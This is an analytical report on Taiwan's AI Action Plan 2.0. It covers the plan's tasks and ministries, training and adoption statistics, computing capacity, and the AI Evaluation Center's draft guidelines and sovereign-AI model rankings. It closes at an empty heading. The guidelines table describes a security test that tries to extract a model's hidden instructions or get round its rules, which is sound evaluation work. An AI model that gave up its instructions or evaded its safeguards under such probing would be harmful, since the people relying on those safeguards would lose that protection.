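# Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0 (2023–2026)

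## From the first plan to the second: aims, tasks and ministries

The Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0 is Taiwan's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) from 2023 to 2026. It succeeded the Taiwan AI Action Plan, which ran from 2018 to 2021. Both are programmes of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. The second plan has five main tasks: training people, building up technology and industry, improving the rules and resources that AI depends on, raising Taiwan's influence abroad, and responding to AI's effects on society.

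Two agencies have large roles in the second plan. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) funds research, and its science and technology office coordinates the plan across ministries. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), which opened in August 2022, is responsible for data governance and for setting up a centre to evaluate AI products.

An Executive Yuan action plan directs ministries and their budgets but, unlike a law, places no legal duties on companies or citizens. The Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates other agencies, lists the second plan among the cabinet's policies and guidelines. Ministries carry out such a plan through their own programmes. For example, the National Science and Technology Council's *邁向新世代前瞻人工智慧研究專案*, a 2025 call for AI research proposals, cites both plans as its basis. Taiwan's legislature did not pass a general AI statute, the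 AI Basic Act, until 23 December 2025, when the second plan had about a year left to run (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, 2025).

### The first plan, 2018–2021

邱 (2025), *探究運用 AI 實現智慧國家之課責制度*, gives a detailed official account of both plans. An official of Taiwan's National Audit Office wrote it after a research stay in the Netherlands, as a study-trip report on AI and accountability rather than an audit of either plan. It traces the first plan to DIGI+, a wider programme for the digital economy covering 2017 to 2025. The cabinet under Lai Ching-te, then premier and now president, approved the first plan on 18 January 2018, according to Taiwan Today's *Cabinet approves plan to spur AI industry development* (2018). A later Ministry of Digital Affairs web page, *AI Application Service Development Environment Promotion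 Program*, gives the date as 18 June 2018, which is probably a slip because the press was already reporting the approval in January.

The first plan also had five tasks. The government would train AI specialists, pick research fields in which Taiwan could lead, make the island a hub for AI innovation, loosen laws and open sites for testing, and bring AI into existing industries. The last task centred on the "five plus two" industries, a government list that included smart machinery, green energy, biotechnology, agriculture and the circular economy. According to *AI for Industrial Innovation*, a page on the government's AI Taiwan portal, the industries would each name about 20 pressing problems, and the government would match them with AI talent to produce more than 100 solutions. The cabinet's science and technology office coordinated the work, mainly among the ministries of science and technology,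 economic affairs, education and labour.

Reports of the budget differ. AI Taiwan's *Cabinet plans to develop the nation’s AI industry* (2018) gives NT$9 billion to NT$10 billion a year, and CNA's *Premier vows to turn Taiwan into AI technology leader*, published on the day of approval, gives about NT$10 billion a year. Taiwan Today gives a total of NT$36 billion, and the government later put it at NT$40 billion. These totals are probably the two ends of one range, since they equal four years at NT$9 billion and at NT$10 billion. The money was to come from the general science and technology budget and from the Forward-looking Infrastructure Development Program, a public investment programme. These figures don't show how much of it was new and how much was existing spending under a new heading.

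The training targets are harder to reconcile. According to AI Taiwan's 2018 report, the science and technology office planned to train 1,000 advanced researchers and 5,000 AI professionals by 2021, and to help develop 100 local start-ups. CNA quotes the head of the same office, Tsai Zse-hong, promising 1,000 researchers and 20,000 engineers over the four years. DeAeth (2018), in *Taiwan’s Board of Science and Technology announces ambitious plan for AI development*, also reported a target of more than 20,000 specialists. The two versions would agree if 5,000 was a yearly target, but neither report describes it that way. Jennings (2019), in *Taiwan will train 10000 AI workers per year*, later reported that Su Tseng-chang, the next premier, had pledged the larger figure of 10,000 a year.

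### What the reported results measure

In June 2023 the science and technology office reported the first plan's main results as 33,000 people trained and "more than 48.7 percent of corporations deploying AI solutions", according to *Executive Yuan announces artificial intelligence plan*, a Taipei Times article reprinted on the government's AI Taiwan portal. The office also pointed to investments by Google, Microsoft and the chip-design software company Synopsys.

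The training total is well above either version of the 2018 target, but it does not show whether Taiwan got its 1,000 advanced researchers, because the office gave one number for everybody. The article describes the 33,000 as people in AI-related industries, while the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *晶片驅動臺灣產業創新* (2025), a later plan for spreading AI through industry, refers to more than 30,000 people able to apply AI. Neither says how long a course had to be to count, or whether the total counts people or enrolments. The unit matters because some of the training targets in the 2025 plan are in person-times, so somebody who takes two courses counts twice.

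The 48.7% figure is weaker evidence. The Ministry of Digital Affairs repeats it in 2025, again without giving a definition, survey or year. The same document puts AI adoption in 2023 at 12.3% of manufacturing and 32.5% of the digital economy. If all three figures used the same measure, well over half of firms in the rest of the economy would have to be adopting AI, which is hard to believe. The 48.7% more likely comes from a sample of larger companies or a looser definition of deploying AI. VentureBeat's *A quarter of Taiwanese companies are well into their AI journey* (2021), which reports on a private survey from the last year of the first plan, also suggests that serious use was lower. In that survey, 67.6% of respondents could not access the data they needed for their business applications.

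The adoption figure also doesn't match any of the published 2018 targets, which counted researchers, professionals, start-ups and AI solutions. There was no announced target for the share of companies using AI by 2021. Without a figure for 2018, there is no way to tell how much adoption rose during the plan, or how much of any increase was due to it.

Foreign companies did invest, but in different ways. Google's 2018 contribution was a training scheme, not a research centre. Smart Taiwan's *Google to foster Taiwanese AI talent* (2018) describes a one-year programme to train over 5,000 people in AI and over 50,000 in digital marketing. It is unknown whether any of those 5,000 are also among the government's 33,000. Microsoft set up an AI research and development centre and planned to invest NT$1 billion over two years and hire 200 researchers over five, according to National Tsing Hua University's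 *攜手製造戰略優勢 加速臺灣企業智慧轉型*. But Microsoft had announced the centre about a week before the cabinet approved the plan, and Lai cited it at the time as a sign that Taiwan was already attractive. Synopsys opened an AI design centre in Hsinchu in 2020, which fits the plan's timing better.

### The second plan, 2023–2026

No action plan covered 2022, the year the government reorganised the agencies involved. The Ministry of Science and Technology became the NSTC, the cabinet's science and technology office became part of the NSTC on 27 July, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) opened in August. Work under the first plan still continued. MODA's *典範案例集* (2025), a collection of company case studies, shows that the AI pilot programme, which subsidised start-ups developing AI, ran from 2019 through 2022 and passed to MODA in 2023.

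Sources also disagree about when the second plan began. The Executive Yuan most likely approved it in February 2023, and the government announced it publicly in June. A Ministry of Digital Affairs document twice dates the approval to February 2023 but later gives April 2024. April 2024 cannot be the date of the original approval, because the government described the plan to the press at the start of June 2023, and Taiwan Today quoted Premier Cho Jung-tai in 2024 as saying that the cabinet had approved it the year before. *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025), a trip report by an NSTC official, also gives 2023.

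The vision is for AI to drive industrial upgrading and help improve social welfare, and for Taiwan to become a rising force in AI worldwide. The headline target in June 2023 was an AI industry worth more than NT$250 billion (about US$8.2 billion at the time) by 2026. AI Taiwan's article does not define the industry or give its starting value, so it is unclear whether the target includes chips and servers, in which Taiwan is strong, or only software and services.

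邱 lists 16 sub-items under the five tasks, with the ministries responsible for each.

| Task | Sub-item | Ministries and agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Higher education | NSTC, Education |
| | School education | Education, MODA |
| | Training for workers and job seekers | MODA, Economic Affairs, Labor |
| Technology and industry | Core technologies in AI software and chips | NSTC, MODA, Economic Affairs |
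| | Growth of the AI software and hardware industries | MODA, Economic Affairs |
| | AI in Taiwan's strongest industries | Manufacturing: Economic Affairs; medicine: Health and Welfare, Economic Affairs |
| | AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms | MODA |
| Operating environment | Data governance and data sharing | MODA; NSTC for research data; other ministries assist |
| | AI law | General: NSTC, MODA; by sector: Health and Welfare, Transportation, Financial Supervisory Commission and others |
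| | An AI evaluation centre, with norms and standards that match international ones | MODA leads; other ministries assist |
| | Access to high-performance computing | NSTC, Transportation |
| International influence | Taking part in international AI organisations | NSTC, MODA |
| | International cooperation on AI | NSTC, Economic Affairs |
| | Contributing Taiwan's AI abilities abroad | NSTC, Economic Affairs |
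| Social issues | Studying AI's impact on society and preparing for it | National Development Council, Labor, Financial Supervisory Commission |
| | Using AI on national and social problems | Council of Agriculture, Economic Affairs, other ministries |

MODA, which did not exist during the first plan, appears in nine of the 16 rows, the NSTC in eight and the Ministry of Economic Affairs in seven. Most of the work is therefore shared, often between ministries of equal rank, which is one reason the plan also provides for a national AI task force. MODA has clear sole or lead responsibility for two things, AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms and the evaluation centre. The division of labour is not entirely settled on paper. In the text accompanying this list, 邱 also names the foreign ministry among those working on international influence, but no sub-item is assigned to it.

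### What changed between the plans

According to 邱, the government justified the second plan on the grounds that the first had done its early work and each task now needed a different emphasis, though this is truer of some tasks than of others.

The government wanted better AI teaching as well as more graduates, and more people who could combine AI with knowledge of another field. The number of people trained still matters a great deal. Slides on Taiwan's talent policy from the 2024 Global HR Forum give yearly targets of 600 researchers, 8,000 applied professionals and 500 extra graduate places. Over four years, the first two would total 34,400 people, close to what the government reported for the entire first plan. All three targets are head counts, so they don't measure improvements in quality.

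The technology and industry task merges two older ones, research leadership and the use of AI in industry. It puts more weight on chips as well as software. It also focuses more on small and medium-sized firms, on the reasoning that most large companies in Taiwan already use AI and can manage without help. The low adoption rate in manufacturing suggests that help is needed. The Ministry of Digital Affairs describes factories with machines too old to supply data for AI to analyse, and small manufacturers that do not know what AI could do for them or which suppliers to approach.

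Under the first plan, the government had already promised small firms pilot projects, data platforms, test sites and a one-stop support service, as AI Taiwan's page on industrial innovation shows. At least one programme has also moved the other way. The AI pilot programme subsidised start-ups until 2022, but the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened it to companies of any kind when it took over the scheme in 2023. The case studies the ministry published in 2025 include projects at the telecoms operator Taiwan Mobile and at Taipei Fubon Bank, both well-resourced companies. The shift towards smaller firms is therefore better read as a priority within the plan than as a rule for every programme.

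Between 2018 and 2021, the international aim was to bring foreign companies and their research to Taiwan. With Google and Microsoft established there, the government judged that stage complete and now wanted Taiwan to join international organisations and work with the leading AI countries. This is harder for the government to control than courting companies with talent, sites and subsidies, because membership of an international body depends on the other members. In January 2025, 邱 was still recommending that Taiwan seek to join AI-related international organisations.

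Regulation changed most sharply between the two plans. *Human-centered AI*, a set of slides by Chen, a deputy minister of the NSTC, translates the old task as "Liberalizing Laws and Opening Test Grounds". The government built a test site for self-driving cars and introduced a law that allowed experiments with unmanned vehicles. It also sent the legislature bills on easier hiring of skilled foreigners and on a financial technology sandbox, which lets firms try out new services under relaxed rules. Officials thought a young technology needed room to develop. By 2023 they were more worried about disinformation, invasions of privacy, discrimination and safety, and they had watched other countries write AI ethics and law into their own strategies. The second plan therefore calls for data governance, AI legislation, norms and standards in line with international ones, and the evaluation centre,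 which MODA launched in December 2023. The same task also continues the earlier opening up through data sharing and access to computing power.

The social task is the only one with no predecessor in the first plan. For one half of it, the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, is to study with the labour ministry and the financial regulator how AI changes jobs and other parts of life, so that the government can prepare. The other half would use AI to help with labour shortages, an ageing population and cutting emissions to net zero, which are much larger challenges than any in the first plan. The June 2023 announcement set a monetary target for the AI industry but no measurable target for either half of the social task.

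## Talent, technology and industry: targets, programmes and results

Ministries fund the plan's economic tasks from their own budgets. They set up multi-year programmes with yearly targets and pay companies, universities or training bodies to carry them out. Even within MODA (數位發展部), the money comes under different headings. In its yearly project evaluations, MODA classes its shared computing pool as public construction and its AI pilot programme as general science and technology. A third programme, for AI applications and training, is part of the Forward-looking Infrastructure Development Program.

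The evaluations mostly count what a programme produced, such as people trained, test sites opened and orders won. These numbers help check whether a programme ran as planned, but they are weaker evidence that workers became more skilled or companies more productive.

### Training

Five agencies share responsibility for the plan's training, so MODA's figures cover only part of it. They still show how broad the category "people trained" can be.

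In 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) trained 5,253 people in AI, according to its April 2026 report to the legislature. Of these, 2,493 learned to develop the technology and 1,749 learned to apply it to problems companies brought in. The other 1,011 were high-school students, who took online courses, went to hands-on camps and presented their work. If the first two groups count as applied professionals, MODA alone supplied a little over half of the national target of 8,000 a year. But the ministry gives no course lengths or test results, so it is unclear how much the trainees learned.

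Some of the older figures are unreliable. In its evaluations for 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) credits one programme with training more than 2,500 people over four years and with 87,128 course enrolments. Not all of the 2,500 studied AI, because the programme also taught data science, connected devices and other digital subjects. The ministry credits an online retail programme, then only in its second year, with nearly 900 trainees over four years and about 87,000 enrolments. Both entries list demonstration sites in Vietnam and Malaysia. Somebody probably pasted text about the training programme into the retail programme's row, though that wouldn't explain why the trainee totals differ.

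The Taiwan Chip-based Industrial Innovation Program, a larger scheme for chips and AI, includes a target for employment after training. Under its AI part, which runs from 2025 to 2028, the Ministry of Digital Affairs is to train 500 people a year who can combine AI with another field. At least half should be in work when the organisers survey them three months after the course. However, the ministry also wants half of the trainees to be employees of small and medium-sized firms, and offers those firms higher subsidies for sending them. Because these trainees already have jobs, the programme could meet its employment target without helping anybody find work, unless the survey leaves them out.

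In a much smaller scheme in 2025, MODA worked with 19 digital companies to train 76 people, and the companies kept 35 of them on. This is better evidence of skill than course enrolment because the companies had seen the trainees work. MODA has also started to define AI skills, publishing guidelines in July 2025 that classify AI jobs and abilities and list relevant courses and certificates. That November, three recruitment sites agreed to start matching their job advertisements to these categories. If employers use the categories, later training figures could be easier to compare with what companies need.

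### The AI pilot programme

The AI pilot programme pays companies to develop new AI products. The cabinet's science and technology office ran it with a department of the economic ministry before it passed to MODA. According to the company interviews in 數位發展部數位產業署's *AI 領航推動計畫 II 典範案例集* (2025), a company usually proposes a project and names a project leader, and expert reviewers then assess the proposal. Successful companies get a subsidy and advice from the reviewers while they build the product and try it out with customers. The programme had supported more than 30 companies by 2025.

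Taiwan Intelligent Robotics, for example, developed a camera system that spots safety violations in chip factories. To train it, the company needed pictures of people working at height without a harness, which it could not safely stage. The reviewers suggested generating the pictures with AI, and the company later applied for a patent on the method. Its customer, a large chip maker, now installs the system in new factories and has taken it to Japan and the United States.

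Daikso, a start-up whose software checks ultrasound scans of babies for hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), complained that the subsidy does not cover costs incurred before the proposal, such as ethics approval and data collection. Large companies, which can now apply too, can more easily pay these costs themselves.

The subsidy's effect is also hard to judge. In Taipei Fubon Bank's case, it probably did more to spread the bank's fraud-detection model than to create it. The bank won a place in the programme in September 2023 for the model, which detects bank accounts used in fraud. By the bank's figures, the model is right more than 50% of the time, against less than 1% for staff checking by hand. The bank started work on it after the pandemic eased in 2022, before it had the subsidy. Its project leader gives the programme more credit for the next stage, when 38 financial institutions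 adopted the model and a university team helped the smaller banks organise their data.

For 2025, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) evaluated the pilot programme as part of a combined AI programme. Despite budget cuts, the combined programme reached 177 test sites against a target of 150 and won 47 orders against a target of five. It also led to NT$442 million in follow-on investment. The programme did well on orders, but the target was probably too low to be a serious test. The reviewers asked MODA to keep tracking whether the products succeed commercially after the trials end.

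Start-ups can also seek investment from the government, though this has been slow. In August 2024 the state-run National Development Fund set aside NT$10 billion over ten years for AI start-ups and other digital companies, to be invested in the first seven years. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the fund had approved six investments by the end of February 2026, almost a year after applications opened. These were worth about NT$76 million, less than 1% of the money set aside, and private investors added about NT$300 million.

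### Shared computing and national capacity

Small software companies often cannot afford the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models. MODA therefore set up a pool of 40 GPUs in 2024, 32 from Nvidia and eight from AMD. Software companies and start-ups apply for time on the GPUs to train or adapt a model, which they then try to turn into a service they can sell.

Sixty companies used the GPU pool in 2024. The Control Yuan found that 22 of them had adapted TAIDE, the government's own language model. Others worked on flood prediction and software that recognises air pollution. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the total had risen to 186 companies and 266 models and services by the end of 2025, and 80 of the companies had a product. The ministry plans to expand the pool to 140 GPUs in 2026.

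More than 40% of the companies developed a product, which is a good result for such a small pool. It is less clear how many of the products sell, and MODA's reviewers recommended that the ministry track commercial results here as well. The pool is too small for training large models from scratch, so it mainly helps companies that build on models made by others.

National computing capacity is mostly the NSTC's responsibility. In November 2024, Taiwan's supercomputers had a combined speed of 103.54 petaflops, according to the Control Yuan. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) This put Taiwan 11th in the world, just behind South Korea, which had about twice as much. Per person, Taiwan was slightly ahead of South Korea but behind Japan and Singapore.

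Most of this capacity was outside the government's research machines. Four public systems, including the one used for TAIDE, had a combined speed of 15.9 petaflops, according to figures that Lin Faa-jeng, an NSTC deputy minister, gave the Taipei Times. Taipei-1, which Nvidia built in cooperation with the economic ministry, had a speed of 22.3 petaflops.

The NSTC wants government supercomputers to reach 480 petaflops by 2029, with 280 from the chip-based programme and 200 from new machines in southern Taiwan. This target is not directly comparable with the 103.54 petaflops of 2024, because it excludes private machines. With those included, the NSTC expects 1,200 petaflops, the Taipei Times reported in June 2025.

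| | Recent speed | Goal for 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Government supercomputers | 15.9 petaflops (four systems) | 480 petaflops |
| All supercomputers in Taiwan | 103.54 petaflops (November 2024) | 1,200 petaflops |

The government therefore has to multiply its own capacity by about 30, while the country as a whole needs a little under 12 times as much. Later NSTC figures give capacity in megawatts, which measure the electricity the computers need. 黃 (2025) reported from an NSTC press conference that capacity would reach 5.1 megawatts by the end of 2025 and 23 megawatts in 2029. These figures can't be converted into petaflops without knowing which chips the government will buy, because newer chips do more computation with the same power. They do suggest that most of the building was still to come, since little more than a fifth of the 2029 capacity was due by the end of 2025.

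Electricity may become a limit. The economic ministry told the Control Yuan that AI would need about 2 gigawatts more power by 2028, and the investigators warned that the grid could affect where companies are willing to build. The government wants private companies to pay for more of the computing. In March 2026 the finance ministry added AI computing centres to the major public infrastructure that qualifies for tax breaks.

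### AI adoption by smaller firms

MODA mostly works through intermediaries to reach smaller firms. In 2025 it helped ten platform companies build AI tools into the services they offer their business members. This produced 50 applications and led more than 2,000 member companies to adopt AI tools. At a separate series of events, 23 software companies showed 204 small businesses simple AI products for marketing, customer service and restaurants.

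The Ministry of Digital Affairs credits the work with platforms for raising AI adoption to 37% in 2025, but does not say what the 37% is a share of. The figure most likely refers to the digital economy, where the ministry put adoption at 32.5% in 2023 and wants it to reach 50% by the end of the chip-based programme in 2028. If so, adoption rose by 4.5 percentage points in two years and must rise by another 13 in three to meet the target. The ministry's explanation for the increase is also doubtful. Two thousand companies could noticeably change the rate only if there were fairly few companies in total, and some firms would have started using AI anyway as the tools became cheaper and better.

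Manufacturing has the same 50% target but started lower, at 12.3% in 2023. The economic ministry is responsible for that target, and its plans include helping 30 small factories a year that have too little data to train a model. AI can generate extra examples of a faulty part, for instance, which the factory can use to train an inspection system.

MODA also reports that 4,614 small and medium-sized firms took up cloud software in 2024 and 2025 through another of its programmes. Some of this software includes AI, but a firm can use cloud software without using AI, so these firms should not be added to the adoption figures.

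### The NT$250 billion target and later programmes

These results can't show whether the AI industry will be worth NT$250 billion in 2026. The follow-on investment from the combined AI programme is less than 0.2% of that sum, and investment is different from output. The total will depend much more on the market and on whether the government counts AI servers and chips. In its April 2026 report to the legislature, MODA gave figures for trainees, GPUs and trade fairs, but not for the value of the AI industry.

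The cabinet has since set a larger target for 2026. In September 2024 it approved a plan for "five trusted industries": semiconductors, AI, defence, security technology and next-generation communications. According to the Control Yuan, the plan's target is more than NT$1 trillion in output from AI, software, cybersecurity and other digital industries. This is over four times the earlier NT$250 billion target for AI, but it covers a much wider group of companies, so Taiwan could meet either target and miss the other. For example, growth in ordinary software could bring total output to NT$1 trillion even if AI fell short.

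The five trusted industries plan is one of several programmes that have taken over or enlarged parts of the second plan. The first was the chip-based programme, which the NSTC adopted in September 2023, months after the government announced the second plan. Its AI part cites the second plan as one of its foundations and includes much of the same work, such as training, AI for small firms and new AI models for particular industries.

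The Ministry of Digital Affairs saw that the new programme would overlap with its existing one for AI applications and training, so it split the work in 2025. The new programme covered generative AI, and the old one covered AI for classification and detection. The new programme was to cover both from 2026, because the old one was due to end in August 2025. But the ministry extended the old programme to May 2026, so the two could cover the same kinds of AI for some months.

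The ten AI infrastructure projects that the cabinet was preparing in mid-2025 go well beyond the second plan. According to the Taipei Times, they include robots, quantum technology and silicon photonics (chips that send data as light), as well as supercomputers and very large data centres. The government wants to increase domestic robot output from NT$4 billion to NT$50 billion within five years.

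It is hard to credit a result to any one plan because the same project can count towards several. A new supercomputer, for example, can count towards the second plan's computing task, the chip-based programme that pays for it, and the ten AI infrastructure projects. The second plan has also become less prominent. At the start of its April 2026 report, the Ministry of Digital Affairs listed the five trusted industries and the ten AI infrastructure projects as policies that guide its work, but not the AI action plan.

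### International influence and social issues

Taiwan has been active abroad, though mostly in forums that were already open to it. In 2025 it joined the other members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a regional economic forum, in the group's first ministerial declaration on digital policy and AI. It also signed a joint statement on AI and human rights through the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports internet freedom, and the coalition extended Taiwan's participation by two years. Neither case shows that the plan gave Taiwan new access, because it was already an APEC member and had been an observer at the coalition since February 2023, too early for the second plan to have helped.

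Taiwan signed digital trade agreements with Britain in June 2025 and with Japan that December. In August 2025 it hosted the first global AI summit of WITSA, an international association of technology industry groups. An AI trade fair in Taipei that summer drew 181 exhibitors and over 50,000 visits. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' evaluation centre has built links with testing bodies in France and the United States.

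The work on social issues is more scattered. Labour shortages are a stated reason for the chip-based programme. In a preparatory project in 2024, machinery companies and researchers developed a generative model that helps new engineers design parts and program the machines that make them, partly to preserve what older workers know before they retire. Makers of turbines and wheel rims tried the model. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that it shortened design and programming time, but does not say by how much.

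To support an ageing population, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) trained 77 instructors in 2025 to teach digital skills to older people, and held 21 events with medical and health-education robots. MODA's reviewers found that the programme had not shown concrete economic benefits from its demonstration sites.

After a request from the legislature in December 2025, MODA also completed assessments of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender equality. None of the three assessments was on employment, which the second plan leaves to other agencies.

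## The Ministry of Digital Affairs and AI evaluation

Under the second plan, MODA is to set up a centre for evaluating AI products and systems, and to promote AI norms and standards that connect with international ones. The ministry's digital industry agency explained why in its March 2024 draft evaluation guidelines, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*. The agency said that worries about bias, privacy and unexplainable systems were holding companies back from using AI, and it hoped that shared tests would give them grounds for trust. MODA also wanted Taiwanese products that met the standards to sell abroad, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023).

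### The evaluation centre

MODA launched the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) on 6 December 2023 at National Taipei University of Technology. Representatives from Meta, Microsoft and the TAIDE team attended. AIEC has two bodies: a committee that sets policy for the evaluation system, and a technical group that reviews the tests. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) and the National Institute of Cyber Security do much of the practical work and prepared the draft guidelines for the ministry.

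A Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript shows that Audrey Tang, then digital minister, invited Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to join a pilot. AIEC could test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anybody can download and run them. But Tang preferred agreements with developers, so that AIEC could test models before release and tell the developers whether each new version had improved or got worse.

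Tang also thought AIEC tested for a broader range of risks than any foreign counterpart, citing ten criteria. The draft guidelines list all ten but contain tests for only five.

### The draft guidelines

The guidelines are voluntary. They are for organisations that develop or use AI in the five industries MODA oversees: information, telecommunications, broadcasting, cybersecurity and the internet.

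MODA took the four risk levels from the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a draft. The top level, unacceptable risk, includes systems that score people on their behaviour or manipulate vulnerable groups in harmful ways. High-risk products include software that screens job applicants, scores credit, decides school admissions or helps sentence criminals. Chatbots and deepfake generators are limited-risk, so companies can choose whether to test them but should warn users about possible harms. Spam filters, video games and everything else are low-risk, and companies manage them as they see fit.

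According to the draft, products with unacceptable risk "will be prohibited". The EU's ban is part of a law, but Taiwan's guidelines are not binding, so MODA could not use them to stop a company from selling a social scoring system.

The five industries also match the high-risk list poorly. Banks, schools, courts and border agencies would use many of the listed systems, but none of these institutions belongs to an industry that MODA oversees. The guidelines do apply to a software company that builds a credit-scoring system for a bank. Their conclusion also invites government agencies at every level to use the guidelines, which goes beyond the stated scope.

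The table gives the ten criteria and the basic tests for language models.

| Criterion | What it means in the draft | Basic test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The product does not harm people, property or the environment, even if part of it fails | None |
| Explainability | People can find or describe how inputs lead to outputs | None |
| Resilience | The product adapts to different settings and needs | None |
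| Fairness | It treats groups and individuals equally | Change a trait such as sex or age and compare the answers |
| Accuracy | Its outputs are close to the true result | Check whether it uses Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Transparency | Users know enough about its purpose, data and design | None |
| Accountability | Its developers can trace its decisions and answer for them | None |
| Reliability | It copes with noise and unexpected input | Ask for the keywords of short texts, and for translations of sentences with errors in them |
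| Privacy | It does not expose facts about individuals | Ask questions and look for identity, phone or credit card numbers in the answers |
| Security | It withstands attacks and unauthorised access | Try to extract its hidden instructions or get round its rules |

MODA acknowledged that the first version of the testing tool covered only what the ministry could automate for large language models. Some of the other criteria would be hard to test this way, because accountability depends on how a company is run and safety often has to be tested in a factory or on a road. For these criteria, the guidelines mostly advise companies to keep records, put named people in charge of monitoring, protect whistleblowers and give people harmed by the product a way to seek redress. The advice is sensible, but nobody is required to check whether a company follows it.

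The accuracy test covers only vocabulary. Testers build a database of Taiwanese words and check whether the model uses them, for example when it translates an English sentence into Traditional Chinese. The word for software is *ruanti* in Taiwan and *ruanjian* in China, so a model trained mostly on Chinese text may well choose the wrong one. Word choice matters to a Taiwanese company that wants to use the model with customers. The test does not check facts, so a model that gave the wrong date for an election would still pass if it used Taiwanese vocabulary.

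The privacy test has a similar weakness, because it looks for numbers in a certain format. It would miss an answer that revealed somebody's illness, and it could count an invented phone number as a leak.

For each of the five criteria, the guidelines describe the test steps but set no pass mark. They also don't specify how many questions to ask or how often to repeat them. Two laboratories could therefore follow the guidelines and reach different verdicts on the same model.

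### An example: screening job applicants

The guidelines recommend testing software that screens CVs, because it is on the high-risk list. This would apply to a language model that a software company builds to read job applications for a telecoms operator and recommend whom to interview.

The company first connects the model to the testing tool through a standard programming interface (API), which lets the tool send questions and collect answers automatically. It also provides the model's settings, including the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary between runs. These settings have to match those of the real product so that the results apply to it. The tester then chooses the criterion, risk level and field of use on a screen.

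To test fairness, the tool uses a list of 16 traits, including sex, age, religion, pregnancy, disability and family care. For example, it might prompt an AI system to recommend whether to interview a 30-year-old man with five years' experience in network maintenance, then repeat the prompt for a woman with the same experience and for a 55-year-old man. Either the tool or a person compares the answers. If the recommendation differs, the changed trait has probably affected it.

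This is an easy way to catch open discrimination, but real applications contain other clues to an applicant's sex and age. Taiwanese men do compulsory military service, so a CV that mentions it usually belongs to a man. The year of a degree indicates the applicant's approximate age, and a gap in employment may suggest time spent looking after children. A test that changes only the word "man" to "woman" will miss a model that gives lower scores to people with such gaps.

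Under the guidelines, the tester checks only whether the answers are consistent, but random variation can make a fair model look almost as inconsistent as a biased one. Suppose a fair model recommends a borderline applicant 60% of the time, whether the applicant is a man or a woman. If the tester asks once about each, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 × 2). If a biased model recommends the man 65% of the time and the woman 55%, its answers will differ 48.5% of the time (0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.55), so counting mismatches would hardly tell the two models apart. The tester would have to ask many times and compare how often each model recommends men and women.

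The test can also raise false alarms, because occupation is one of the 16 traits and an applicant's previous occupation is a good reason to change a hiring recommendation. Consistency also doesn't prove quality, since a model that rejected every applicant would pass.

Researchers at Stanford University found a related problem in BBQ, a well-known bias test that asks multiple-choice questions with key information left out. According to 商傳媒's *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (2026), a biased model can appear unbiased if it notices that information is missing and answers "don't know", while an unbiased model that doesn't notice can appear biased. The test therefore partly measures reading comprehension. MODA's test works differently, but a model could likewise answer an obvious question about sex carefully and still treat full CVs unequally.

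The Stanford work also supports AIEC's choice to write tests in Traditional Chinese rather than translate them. Most safety tests are in English, and the researchers found that translating them can make them unreliable, because a model's safeguards may fail in another language.

### Test results

Companies had submitted 90 products and models to AIEC for evaluation by the end of 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. AIEC had also tested 77 open-source language models on its own initiative. The ministry does not report how many of the 90 passed or which criteria they were tested on, so the number is evidence of demand for the service but little evidence of the quality of Taiwanese AI.

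AIEC's published results come from a different kind of test, which compares how well models fit Taiwan. AIEC had evaluated 163 language models by late July 2026, according to 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026), and 188 when MODA announced results on 2 September. The ministry's target for 2026 was a running total of 145 open-source models. AIEC has probably met it, but the 188 include closed models such as OpenAI's, and if more than 43 are closed, the total falls short.

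OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol came first in the ministry's sovereign AI evaluation in September, followed by Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro (吳, 2026, *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*). A model from the Taiwanese company Yating (雅婷智慧) came fourth. Lin Yi-jing, the digital minister, said it has only 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while each of the top three has more than a trillion. Smaller models need less power and computing equipment, so the result is encouraging for Taiwanese developers who can't afford to build trillion-parameter models.

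The test covers language, knowledge of society, and "Taiwan values", such as support for democracy. AIEC takes the language questions from the Chinese paper of Taiwan's university entrance exam and the society questions from the social studies paper. Both sets of questions come from the past five years, according to *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* (邱立, 2026).

Exam questions are a reasonable starting point because they have clear answers and were written for Taiwanese readers. But past papers are public, and developers may have included them in training data, on purpose or by accident, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. The ranking is also a doubtful guide to general ability, since Gemini-2.5-Pro was more than a year old when it came third, ahead of many newer models.

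The values questions are more contentious. Lin told reporters that they cover matters on which Taiwan's government and opposition agree with each other but not with China. One is the role of the media, which are meant to hold the government to account in Taiwan but speak for it in China. Choosing questions this way keeps AIEC out of domestic politics. However, a model built in any democracy would probably answer the media question correctly without knowing much about Taiwan. The values score may therefore be better at separating Chinese models from the rest than at showing which models understand Taiwan.

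None of the three parts tests security, privacy or equal treatment. A company choosing a customer service model could use the ranking to see which models are likely to sound Taiwanese, but would need other tests to find out which leak personal data.

### What a pass means

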